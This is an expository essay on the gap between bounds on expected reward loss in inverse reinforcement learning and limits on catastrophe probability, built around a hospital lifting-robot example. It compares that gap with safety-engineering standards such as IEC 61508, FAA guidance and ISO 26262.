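Suppose a robot drops the patient in one lift out of 100 and otherwise performs as well as possible. A learner draws 1,000 plausible reward functions, which differ in how many points they deduct for a fall. The policy loss is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 if the deduction is 20 points and 0.8 if it is 80. If the deduction is less than 90 points under 96% of the plausible reward functions, the true 95% quantile of the loss is below 0.9, and the robot gets its certificate with enough samples. But the patient falls in one lift out of 100 under all of the reward functions, including the 4% that the certificate doesn't cover. More demonstrations might raise the confidence from 95% to 99.9%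 without preventing any falls.

A policy can also miss the bound without failing severely. A robot that never drops anyone but lifts very slowly could miss the 0.9 target under most plausible rewards, because the nurse probably cares about time.

The reason is visible in a formula that Brown and colleagues use for expected return:

expected return = Σ *u*(*s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The *occupancy* *u*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. It depends on the policy, the starting states and the transition probabilities. The reward *r* enters only afterwards, as a price on each visit. Changing the reward while keeping the policy fixed changes how bad it is to enter a state and has no effect on how often the robot enters it.

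An engineer can therefore estimate *p* without the nurse's reward, by running the policy and recording which episodes contain the catastrophe. The occupancy of the catastrophic state is an imperfect substitute for *p* because it discounts late failures and counts repeated failures within an episode separately. Suppose one car has ten collisions in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine, while another has one collision in every episode. Both average one collision per episode before discounting, but *p* is 0.1 for the first car and 1 for the second.

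The distinction matters in the training of language models as well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) gives a way to calculate an upper bound on the mean of a safety measure from *m* samples. It takes the sample average and adds

(*b* − *a*) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2*m*),

where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values. With harm scores between 0 and 1 and 1,000 samples, the margin is 0.039 at 95% confidence and 0.059 at 99.9%. The confidence level here concerns an unlucky sample instead of a misunderstood nurse, but the bounded quantity is again a mean. An average harm score of 0.01 could come from 1,000 faintly objectionable answers, or from 990 harmless ones and ten that are as bad as the scale allows.

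### A driving test with collisions

Brown and Niekum also tried their bound on a task with an obvious catastrophe. In their simulator, a car moves faster than the surrounding traffic on a three-lane highway. At each step it can stay in its lane or move left or right, including off the road on either side. The reward is a weighted sum of six features, five for the car's lateral position and one for being in a collision. The discount factor of 0.9 and the weight scaling are the same as in the grid worlds.

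The experiment used one demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. It then calculated bounds on the policy loss of three hand-built policies. The first avoids collisions and prefers the right-hand lane. The second stays on the road but changes lanes at random and ignores other cars. The third stays on the road and tries to hit other cars. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, along with the worst-case bound from feature matching.

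| Policy | Collisions | Bound on policy loss (95% confidence, 0.95 quantile) | Bound from feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, prefers right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

Brown and Niekum tested whether the newer bound could rank the policies correctly after a single demonstration, and it did. The feature-matching bound ranked the safe policy last. That policy keeps to the right, while the demonstrator moved across all three lanes. Because the car is always in some lane but seldom in a collision, the difference in lanes dominated the comparison. The newer bound is clearly better for choosing among candidate policies.

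The bound's values are much less informative than its ranking. The safe policy has a bound of 0.85 and the policy that ignores other cars has a bound of 1.09, but their collision counts differ by nearly 14. Someone who saw only the 1.09 could not tell that the policy causes collisions. Brown and Niekum do not state how long the runs were, so readers cannot convert the counts into a rate per episode or per mile. The safe policy's 0.85 presumably reflects uncertainty about lane preference, since the demonstration does not show how much the driver minds staying on the right.

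Could 0.85 at least rule out a collision? The collision weight can be at most 1 in size, and only if all the lane weights are zero. Counting steps from 0, a single step in collision at step *t* then costs 0.9^*t*:

- at step 0, 1.00
- at step 1, 0.90
- at step 2, 0.81
- at step 10, 0.35

A policy that has one collision at step 2 of *every* episode, and is otherwise perfect, loses at most 0.81, so it satisfies the bound of 0.85 even though *p* = 1. If the collision weight were one sixth, an equal share among the six features, the loss from the same collision would be only 0.135. Long-run behaviour has little effect on the return. A car that drives perfectly through step 23 and is in collision at every later step loses at most 10 × 0.9²⁴ = 0.80, which is also within the bound.

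This calculation uses the largest loss that the scaling permits, so it holds whatever the demonstrations show about the collision weight.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that a threshold in raw reward units is uninterpretable, so it divides the policy loss by the loss of a policy that acts at random. A normalised loss of 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random. This normalised loss limits *p* in one special case, when acting at random always ends in a catastrophe, every catastrophe loses at least as much return as acting at random does on average, and no episode beats V\*. A normalised loss of 0.01 then implies that *p* is at most 0.01. Outside that case, the normalised loss is still only a ratio of averages, and it is 0 for A, B and C.

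### Would a large enough penalty be sufficient?

An obvious objection is that 0.81 is far too small a penalty for a car crash. If the penalty were large enough, any policy with a high expected return would have to avoid the catastrophe, and a bound on expected return would be enough. Engineers often use such penalties, and under some conditions they can prove that this works.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the conditions for a system without randomness. It calls a state *viable* if some way of acting from it avoids failure forever. From any other state, failure is certain. Once a patient has started to slide off the robot's arms, the state may already be non-viable. If failure always follows within some fixed number of steps *T* of entering a non-viable state, then every optimal policy is safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value. Raising the penalty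 further does no harm, and the optimal policies still earn as much as any safe policy can.

The penalty has to outweigh everything the robot could gain on its way to failure, after discounting. For task rewards between 0 and 1, their formula gives a sufficient penalty of

[(1 − γ^(*T*+1)) / (1 − γ) + 1/γ] / γ^*T*.

With γ = 0.9, this penalty is about 5 if failure follows within two steps, 82 for 20 steps, and more than 2,100 for 50. Its size also depends on how well the task reward is written. In a simulated satellite, Massiani and colleagues found that any positive penalty was enough when the reward was 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right height, even if it was moving too fast to stay there, the penalty had to reach 111.

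*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) reaches a similar result, also assuming that a safe action exists and that unsafe actions lead to failure within a fixed number of steps. For softmax policies, which never rule out an action completely, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves the weaker result that, for any tolerance, any large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe to within that tolerance.

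The hospital robot does not meet the first condition, since its wheels slip by chance. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, deal with random transitions in tasks that always end. They set the reward for an unsafe ending below

(*R*_min − *R*_max) × *D* / *C*,

or below *R*_min if that is lower. *R*_min and *R*_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, and *D* is the longest expected time to the end of the task under any policy. *C* measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. With rewards between −1 and 0, *D* = 20 and *C* = 0.1, the threshold is −200, and with *C* = 0.01 it is −2,000. Below the threshold, every optimal policy makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as it can be.

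The lowest achievable probability of catastrophe may still be too high. If wheel slips make even the most careful policy drop one patient in 500, an optimal policy under this penalty will also drop one in 500, and its policy loss will be zero. The theorem also requires *C* to be above zero, which fails if two policies have identical chances of a safe ending from every state. Very large penalties can also slow learning, as they did in experiments by Nangue Tasse and colleagues in which an agent crossed a small grid with a pool of lava.

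Penalties are particularly bad at producing a chosen, non-zero level of risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with a robot that can stay put, for a reward of 0, or take a risky action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The designers are willing to let it take the risky action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes that action if the penalty for failure is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency from 0 to 100% is equally good, so the optimiser might return any of them. Designers who want a specific limit have to write it as a separate constraint, such as a chance constraint. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) also proves that no reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the current step, can express any of the standard formulas for risk aversion. Such a reward always has a best policy that doesn't depend on the past,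 whereas a risk-averse agent may need to base its actions on how much it has already gained or lost.

All the results about penalties concern exactly optimal policies, whereas a certificate covers policies within ε of optimal. Catastrophes can account for that entire shortfall of ε. By the inequality above, with ε = 0.9 and *G* = 0.2, reducing *p* to one in 100,000 takes a penalty large enough to make *H* about 110,000. *Safe Start* (2026), which studies optimisation under extreme risks, uses weights of a similar size. It multiplies the risk term by the reciprocal of the rare event's probability, so an event with a probability of one in 100,000 gets a weight of 100,000.

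Rescaling the reward then cancels the gain. If the fall has a weight of −110,000 and the other weights add up to one in absolute value, restoring a total of one means dividing every weight by 110,001. The allowance of 0.9 shrinks to about 0.000008. A certificate of 0.9 on the rescaled reward would be as uninformative about falls as before, and tightening it to 0.000008 requires an extremely precise estimate of the policy's average return. Nearly all the work of reaching that precision would be estimating how often the patient falls, because each fall now moves the average so much. Massiani and colleagues also say that their proof fails when a neural network represents the policy, and they leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case.

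Engineers also need a source for the penalty. They can add it to an inferred reward by hand, but they must first decide which event it applies to, and at that point they could measure *p* directly. To infer the penalty instead, they would need demonstrations that show how much worse a fall is than a jolt, but a careful nurse's demonstrations include no falls.

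## Can demonstrations show how bad a catastrophe would be?

A nurse who never lets a patient fall still reveals something about falls, through the trouble the nurse takes to avoid them. Suppose the nurse wheels patients to the X-ray department, a job the robot will later take over. The short route goes down a steep ramp, where the wheelchair tips over on one trip in ten. The long route follows a level corridor and costs 2 points in lost time. (We have invented these numbers too.) If a fall costs *D* points, the ramp costs 0.1 × *D* per trip on average. A nurse who always takes the corridor must therefore think that

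0.1 × *D* ≥ 2, which means *D* ≥ 20.

Choosing the corridor sets no upper limit on the penalty a nurse assigns to a fall. A nurse who assigns a penalty of 20 and a nurse who assigns 20,000 both take the corridor, as long as the first one breaks the tie in favour of caution.

Now the robot moves to a building with the same kind of ramp and a longer corridor that costs 3 per trip. If it has settled on 20, the lowest cost that explains the nurse's choice, it expects the ramp to cost 2 and takes it. If the true cost is 20,000, the ramp's expected cost is 2,000 per trip, which is 2,000 − 3 = 1,997 more than the corridor's.

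A nurse who sometimes errs gives slightly more information, because under the softmax rule how often the nurse takes the ramp depends on how much worse it is than the corridor. With β = 1, the nurse takes the corridor on 50% of trips if *D* is 20, on 88% if it is 40 and on 99.97% if it is 100. A few dozen trips can distinguish 20 from 40. But it would take about 9,000 trips, all by the corridor, to raise the odds of 20,000 against 100 by a factor of twenty, and about 10⁴³ to do the same for 20,000 against 1,000. Skalse and Abate's proof that ambiguity does no harm in the original environment assumes that the demonstrator's probabilities are known exactly, and here the relevant ones are far too small to measure. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, even exact knowledge of the behaviour generally does not determine the ranking of policies.

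The lower limit of 20 also depends on assumptions about the nurse. Skalse and Abate point out that most work assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator, but people are often sensitive to risk. A nurse who dislikes gambles might take the corridor even if the penalty for a fall were only 10. The learner must also know which options the nurse had. If the corridor was closed one day and the nurse had to use the ramp, a learner that thinks the corridor was open will conclude that the penalty for a fall is at most 20. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, a robot learns the wrong reward if it overestimates the human's options and learns nothing if it underestimates them.

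### Scale and prior assumptions

The figure of 20 is meaningful only relative to the corridor's 2. Brown and Niekum require the weights to add up to one, so if a fall is 20,000 times as bad as a point of lost time, the fall has a weight of about 0.99995 and the point has a weight of about 0.00005. This scaling reduces the robot's loss from 1,997 to 0.0998. However much worse a fall is than lost time, the loss from taking the ramp cannot exceed 0.1, because the fall's weight is at most 1 and a fall happens on one trip in ten.

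Brown and Niekum place a uniform prior on these weights, treating all values as equally likely before any demonstrations. This makes severe catastrophes improbable, even though the prior sounds neutral. Once the learner has seen the nurse choose the corridor, and knows that both weights are penalties, it gives a 32% probability to a fall carrying a penalty of 20 to 30 points and only about 0.1% to a penalty of 20,000 or more. A 95% or 99% quantile leaves out that 0.1%. The nurse's behaviour provides no evidence against the severe penalties, so their low probability comes entirely from the prior.

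Other priors give very different answers. In one of their grid worlds, Bajgar and colleagues put a uniform prior between −100 and 0 on each of the rewards for mud, water and lava. An ordinary step has a reward of −1, so no amount of evidence could lead this learner to infer that lava is 1,000 times as bad as a step. That limit is harmless in an illustration but would matter a good deal in a hospital. If *D* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 points, then after the corridor demonstration the 95% quantile of the loss from always taking the ramp in the new building is 6.6. If the range extends to 100,000, with the same nurse, demonstrations and robot policy, the quantile is about 9,500.

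The demonstrations also don't show what exactly is bad about the ramp. If the chair tips over on one trip in ten, a penalty of 20 for each fall has the same average as a penalty of 2 for each trip, perhaps because the ride is bumpy. On a wetter ramp where the chair tips over every other time, the first penalty would average 10 per trip and the second would still be 2. The wetter ramp is a case of the transfer problem that Skalse and Abate identified. If a reward can depend on the outcome of an action, it can explain the demonstrations perfectly and still be as wrong as their measure of distance allows once the transition probabilities change in a single state.

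### Hazards the features leave out

In these examples the learner has a weight for falls. Suppose instead that a robot's only features for a lift are the force on the patient's back and the tilt of the body, so none registers the drip line in the patient's arm. A lift that pulls out the line and one that leaves it in place can then have identical feature values. Every possible set of weights gives them the same reward, so a bound on policy loss will treat them as equally good at any confidence level. More demonstrations won't help, because the learner has no weight for the drip line to adjust.

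*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) studies a related problem with hand-written rewards. A designer writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target while keeping off the grass. The training world has no lava, but the test world does. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the training world, so it is unsure about anything that never came up there and plans cautiously. In two of the four test conditions, the robot had no built-in indicator for lava but still avoided it using raw observations. This is a useful defence against unfamiliar things, but it relies on the robot's sensors registering a difference, so a robot whose camera cannot see the drip line would have no reason for caution.

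### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

In the grid-world test where Brown and Niekum found that their bounds were often too low, the demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random action 20% of the time. They had set the assumed reliability, which they call *c* and which plays the role of β, to 50, as if the demonstrator were nearly perfect. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than those from feature matching. Brown and Niekum could see which values worked because they knew the true rewards in their simulation, which a hospital would not know.

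The ramp shows why this matters for severity. A tired nurse who picks a route at random on 20% of trips takes the ramp on 10% of them, however bad a fall would be. A learner that sees nine trips by the corridor and one by the ramp, and assumes the softmax rule, finds that the best-fitting cost of a fall is

*D* = 20 + (10 × ln 9)/β.

This gives 20.4 for β = 50, 42 for β = 1 and 240 for β = 0.1. A higher β models the nurse as more reliable, so the learner treats the slip more as a deliberate judgement that the ramp is almost as good as the corridor.

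Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that a higher assumed β makes a learner more confident, and that after a mistaken choice the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β rises. Assuming a low β when the human is perfect does much less damage, because the true reward remains among those that fit best. They therefore advise engineers to err on the low side, or to measure β by asking people to act on a known reward. In their simulations, a β fitted to five responses for each of four known rewards worked about as well as the true β. A hospital could measure β with harmless tasks, though a nurse may be more careful on a ramp than in a calibration exercise.

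Researchers differ on how worried to be about errors in the model of the human. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that, under certain assumptions, a more accurate model of the human leads to a more accurate reward, and it finds the same pattern with real human demonstrations. A wrong β on its own only rescales the inferred reward, but Skalse and Abate prove that any other kind of error in the softmax model can change how the reward ranks policies. The tolerance for a wrong β doesn't help with the tired nurse, because random slips do not follow the softmax rule and the learner cannot rescale the whole reward when the corridor's penalty is fixed at 2.

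### Hedging against an unknown severity

A learner may not need to know how bad a catastrophe is if it can choose a policy that does acceptably under all the plausible answers. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a small grid of white and red cells and a goal in the centre. A single demonstration shows that red is worse than white, but not how much worse, and the robot has to reach the goal from a different starting cell. Under the most likely reward, red is only marginally worse, so the policy based on that reward takes some risk with red cells. Brown and Niekum then improved that policy by repeatedly changing the action in whichever cell most reduced the 99% value-at-risk of the policy loss. The final policy avoids the red cells.

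The same approach partly works for the ramp. The table gives the 99% quantile of the policy loss for each route in the new building. It uses normalised weights with a uniform prior, after the nurse has demonstrated that the penalty for a fall is at least 20.

| Cost of the corridor | Always take the ramp | Always take the corridor | Route with the lower value | Best route if a fall costs 20,000 |
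|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.046 | Corridor | Corridor |
| 5 | 0.098 | 0.140 | Ramp | Corridor |

When the penalty for taking the corridor is 3, hedging correctly sends the robot along it, although the robot doesn't know whether the penalty for a fall is 20 or 20,000. When the corridor penalty is above about 4.1, hedging sends the robot down the ramp, even though a fall penalty of 20,000 would make the corridor worth taking at any penalty up to 2,000. The learner hedges only over penalties that its prior makes reasonably likely, and the normalisation limits how much the severe ones can count.

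### Small errors on the data, large losses in use

A learned reward can also fit nearly all the data and still be badly wrong about the ramp. Suppose the data cover 100,000 trips, only one of them by the ramp. The learner estimates the penalty for the ramp trip at 2 points instead of 2,000 and gets every other trip exactly right. Its average error is 1,998/100,000, or about 0.02 points per trip. This average is small because ramp trips are rare in the data, but a robot that optimises this reward in the new building takes the ramp every time and loses 1,997 points per trip.

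Tien, He and colleagues found this pattern in three simulated robot tasks (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022). They trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs of episodes, each labeled with the better episode, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
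|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In nearly all the training episodes for the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a shorter distance. The two measures agree in front of the face. Behind the head, the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves away, so the robot learned to carry the spoon towards and even past the back of the patient's head. Under the learned reward, this policy scored 277 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. Under the true reward, they scored −27 and 129. Missing features did not cause the error, because the learner had all the information it needed about each state.

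Language models trained on human preferences have a similar problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because optimisation pushes the model towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. These can include repetitive or overlong answers that score well but that people judge to be poor. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to the old examples that the new policy would be likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting can make one ramp trip count for more, but it cannot add a kind of episode that is missing from the data.

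### Asking about the dangerous cases

One remedy is to ask the nurse about the ramp directly. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) have the robot calculate the value-at-risk of its policy loss from each possible starting state and ask the demonstrator what to do in the state where it is highest. The robot can also act out its own plan from that state and let the person mark the good and bad parts instead of demonstrating the task. It stops asking once the highest value-at-risk falls below a threshold. In a driving simulator, the robot asked more about rare situations when it started with more demonstrations. In a grid with a barrier, asking at random took about 3.45 times as many demonstrations as this method to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

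Questions like these can produce the upper limit that ordinary demonstrations lack. Suppose the nurse is perfectly reliable and a fall carries a penalty of 20,000 points. The robot asks which route the nurse would take if the corridor's penalty were 4 points, then 8, then 16, doubling each time. The nurse still chooses the corridor at 1,024 but chooses the ramp at 2,048. These ten answers place *D* between 10,240 and 20,480 without a fall. However, if a point is a minute, the last question is about a corridor that takes 34 hours to walk, and it is doubtful that anyone's answer would mean much. Some nurses would refuse the ramp however large the corridor's penalty, which leaves *D* without an upper limit. The robot may also stop before it asks these questions, because with normalised weights the loss from taking the ramp is always below 0.1, and a stopping threshold of 0.1 would let it stop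 with the severity still unknown.

Bajgar and colleagues choose questions by how much the answers should reveal about whether the robot's current actions are nearly optimal. They point out that once the robot knows to avoid a state, this method gives it no reason to ask exactly how bad the state is. That saves the expert's time and is enough for their guarantee on expected return. In the first building, the robot needs to know only that the corridor is better, but it has to ask again in the second because the corridor's penalty has changed. Their alternative method chooses questions for what they reveal about the reward itself, so the robot might keep asking about severity. Even then, a softmax nurse's choices barely distinguish 1,000 from 20,000 unless the questions involve detours with very large penalties.

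Less skilled demonstrators might take the ramp now and then. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start with a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within that limit. They tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew just one. As the number of demonstrators grew from one to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

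For catastrophes, this information mostly works in the wrong direction. Suppose a trainee takes the ramp on one trip in 100 and the hospital declares that the trainee loses at most 1 point per trip on average. Leaving normalisation aside, that means

0.01 × (0.1 × *D* − 2) ≤ 1, so *D* ≤ 1,020.

The trainee's demonstrations therefore put an upper limit on how bad a fall can be, and that upper limit is wrong if the declared limit is too low. To show that a fall is very bad, someone also has to supply a minimum shortfall. Kim and colleagues allow for this by adding known performance gaps between demonstrators. If the hospital states that the careful nurse beats the trainee by at least 10 points per trip, *D* must be at least 10,020. But the hospital could hardly arrive at that 10 without already having a view on how bad a fall is. Kim and colleagues also suggest an extra penalty for actions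 that no demonstrator takes, so that the learner doesn't treat them as optimal, but the engineers have to choose the size of the penalty.

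## How does safety engineering state its requirements?

Safety engineers ask people to decide beforehand how bad each event, such as a fall, would be, rather than inferring it from a nurse's behaviour. They then limit how often each event may happen. The best-known general procedure is in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics or software. Standards for cars, railways and chemical plants build on it.

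### From a hazard to a number

*An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) describes how the standard derives a target from a hazard. The steps below apply this process to the hospital robot, with invented numbers.

1. Name the event. The robot's arms tilt too far while carrying a patient, who slides off and falls.
2. Rate its severity and the exposure to it. The fall could kill a frail patient. A robot that does 20 six-minute lifts a day does 7,300 lifts a year, which take 730 hours.
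3. Estimate how often the event would start without protection. Engineers expect the robot to tilt its arms too far once every two years, or once in 14,600 lifts.
4. Set a tolerable frequency. The hospital accepts one fall from this cause per 1,000 years of robot operation.
5. Divide up the risk reduction. Going from one in two years to one in 1,000 takes a factor of 500. A belt would hold the patient in half of these cases, which leaves a factor of 250 for a tilt cut-off, a separate device that locks the arms when they reach ten degrees.
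6. Fix the target for the cut-off. It may fail on at most one in 250 of the occasions when the robot needs it, a probability of 0.004.

For this cause alone, the per-episode failure probability is then

*p* = 1/14,600 × 1/2 × 1/250 = 1/7,300,000.

The multiplication assumes that the belt and the cut-off fail independently of each other and of whatever made the arms tilt.

Step 4 takes the most judgement. IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk by the current values of society, and Ladkin objects that this leaves unclear whose acceptance counts. He argues that, taken literally, the definition makes German roads safe despite more than 5,000 deaths a year, because people go on driving. English law also requires employers to reduce a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

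Benefits therefore count when people set the limit, but after that, the robot's other lifts don't affect whether it complies. Policy B from earlier, which has one catastrophe in 1,000 episodes and no policy loss, would exceed the limit by a factor of 7,300, however much its ordinary returns improved.

A limit on the risk of each event doesn't automatically limit the total risk. If the hospital wants at most one fall in 100,000 lifts from all causes, it can accept 73 causes like this one. Ladkin criticises IEC 61508 for focusing on single events, since removing one hazard can make another worse. Engineers once tested a jet fuel that burned less fiercely after a crash, but it would have needed new delivery systems, which might have made engine failures in flight more likely. IEC 61508 gave no guidance on such trade-offs.

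### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 sorts targets into four *safety integrity levels*, of which level 4 is the strictest. At each level, the target for a function needed no more than about once a year, such as the tilt cut-off, is a probability of failure on demand. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour, which the last column of the table converts to a rate per six-minute episode.

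| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability per six-minute episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ |

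The cut-off's target of 0.004 puts it in level 2.

The conversion works as follows. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per hour, the chance of at least one in *t* hours is

1 − e^(−λ*t*) ≈ λ*t*,

where the approximation is good as long as λ*t* is small. Six minutes is 0.1 hours, so a level 3 function, at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, has a probability of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ of failing in one episode.

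The assumption of a constant rate may not suit a lift. If most failures happen when the arms take the patient's weight, the risk depends more on the number of lifts than on the hours of operation, and a lift that takes twice as long is not twice as dangerous. The figure also covers only one safety function, whereas *p* covers falls from every cause.

A fault can also go unnoticed and leave later episodes unprotected. Suppose a device develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour and engineers test it every *T* hours. A fault then stays hidden for *T*/2 hours on average, so the probability of failure on demand is about λ*T*/2. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) works through an example from the process industry, in which pressure sensors trigger a pair of shut-off valves. Each valve develops 2.1 hidden dangerous faults per million hours and is tested yearly, so one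 valve alone would fail on about nine demands in 1,000.

Either valve can shut off the flow. If the valves failed independently, both would fail on about one demand in 9,000. But the Association assumes that a tenth of the faults disable both at once, through a shared cause such as dirt in the pipe, which raises the probability to about one in 950. The complete system, with its sensors and computer, fails on one demand in 777. More cautious assumptions about shared causes and about faults that the yearly test misses raise this to one in 295, which is more than double but still within level 2.

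Ladkin reports a complaint by the software engineer Martyn Thomas that the standard gives designers no guidance on functions below the lowest level. One example is a function that may fail once in 10,000 hours, a rate that can be hard to achieve and that people's safety may depend on. At the top of the scale, the standard accepts no claim of a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system.

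### Aircraft and cars

Aviation also ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity. The table gives the limits for large passenger aircraft from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on how manufacturers can comply with its safety rules.

| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect on people | Average probability per flight hour |
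|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

"Catastrophic" has a narrower meaning in aviation than "catastrophe" has in the hospital example. Dropping one patient would count as "hazardous" on the aviation scale, and the limit for hazardous failures, 10⁻⁷ per hour, is equivalent to one fall in 100 million six-minute lifts.

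The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the figure of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as one failure condition's share of the total accident rate allowed for aircraft systems. The general aim is less than one accident caused by these systems in ten million flight hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours, a single condition at the limit has about a 5% chance of occurring. If all 100 were at the limit, they would cause five accidents on average.

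The FAA treats calculated probabilities as support for engineering judgement, and generally does not accept a calculation alone as showing that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. Manufacturers must also assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and the failure must not be catastrophic. They must look for hidden faults too. If a backup has a one in 1,000 chance of being broken without anyone knowing, the part it backs up may fail no more than about once in a million hours, so that the probability of both failing is about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

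The main standard for cars is ISO 26262, which was adapted from IEC 61508 and reached its second edition in 2018. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, for how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and for how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. Together, the three ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D. A sudden loss of braking on a motorway gets the highest rating on all three, which puts it at level D. If any one of those ratings were a step lower, the level would be C. The third rating depends on whether a person can react, so a driverless car will often get the worst score on it.

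ISO 26262 gives level D a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour that would defeat the safety goal, and level C a target of fewer than 10⁻⁷. These targets cover only random hardware failures, so a car can meet them and still crash when its hardware works but its software misjudges a bend.

### Conditions that must always hold

A target of one failure in 250 demands means little until someone defines what the cut-off must prevent. The definition is usually a hard constraint, a condition that must hold at every step of every episode. For the lift, the arms must never tilt more than ten degrees while carrying a patient. A tilt of 11 degrees violates this constraint even if the patient is unhurt and the rest of the lift is perfect. Engineers set such limits some way below the point where harm begins, to leave time to react.

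Many hard constraints limit a physical quantity, such as the force on a patient's back or the speed of an arm. The industrial robot standard ISO 10218, for example, has long limited a robot to 250 millimetres per second while someone guides it with hand controls at reduced speed. Others set a minimum distance, such as the separation that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft. An *interlock* blocks an action until some condition holds. On the Boeing 767, a hydraulic and mechanical interlock prevents the engines from going into reverse thrust unless the landing gear is down and carrying the aircraft's weight.

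A single specification can contain both kinds of requirement: "The arms shall not tilt by more than ten degrees while carrying a patient, and the device that enforces this shall fail on at most one demand in 250." The first half defines a violation, and the second limits how often the device may fail to prevent one.

Two accidents that Ladkin describes show that a safety constraint and the device enforcing it can fail separately. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after one engine went into reverse thrust in flight. Nobody had known of a way for the interlock meant to prevent this to fail, but later tests found that its rubber seals could become brittle with age and shed particles, which could jam a valve. The constraint was right, but the device enforcing it could fail. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed fast on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its logic required weight on the wheels before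 allowing reverse thrust or raising the wing panels that press the aircraft onto its wheels. For about nine seconds it did not register the landing, so the crew had neither. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. The logic worked as its designers had specified, but the condition they chose was wrong for that landing.

Enforcing a constraint also requires a safe way to stop. British trains have a handle that the driver must keep pressed. If the driver collapses and lets go, the emergency brakes come on, and a stationary train is usually safe. But a robot that freezes while lifting a patient leaves the patient in the air. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) outline a safety argument for learned systems in which the developer must show separately that the fail-safe state is safe and that the system can reach it safely. They also warn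 that excessive constraints may reduce overall safety.

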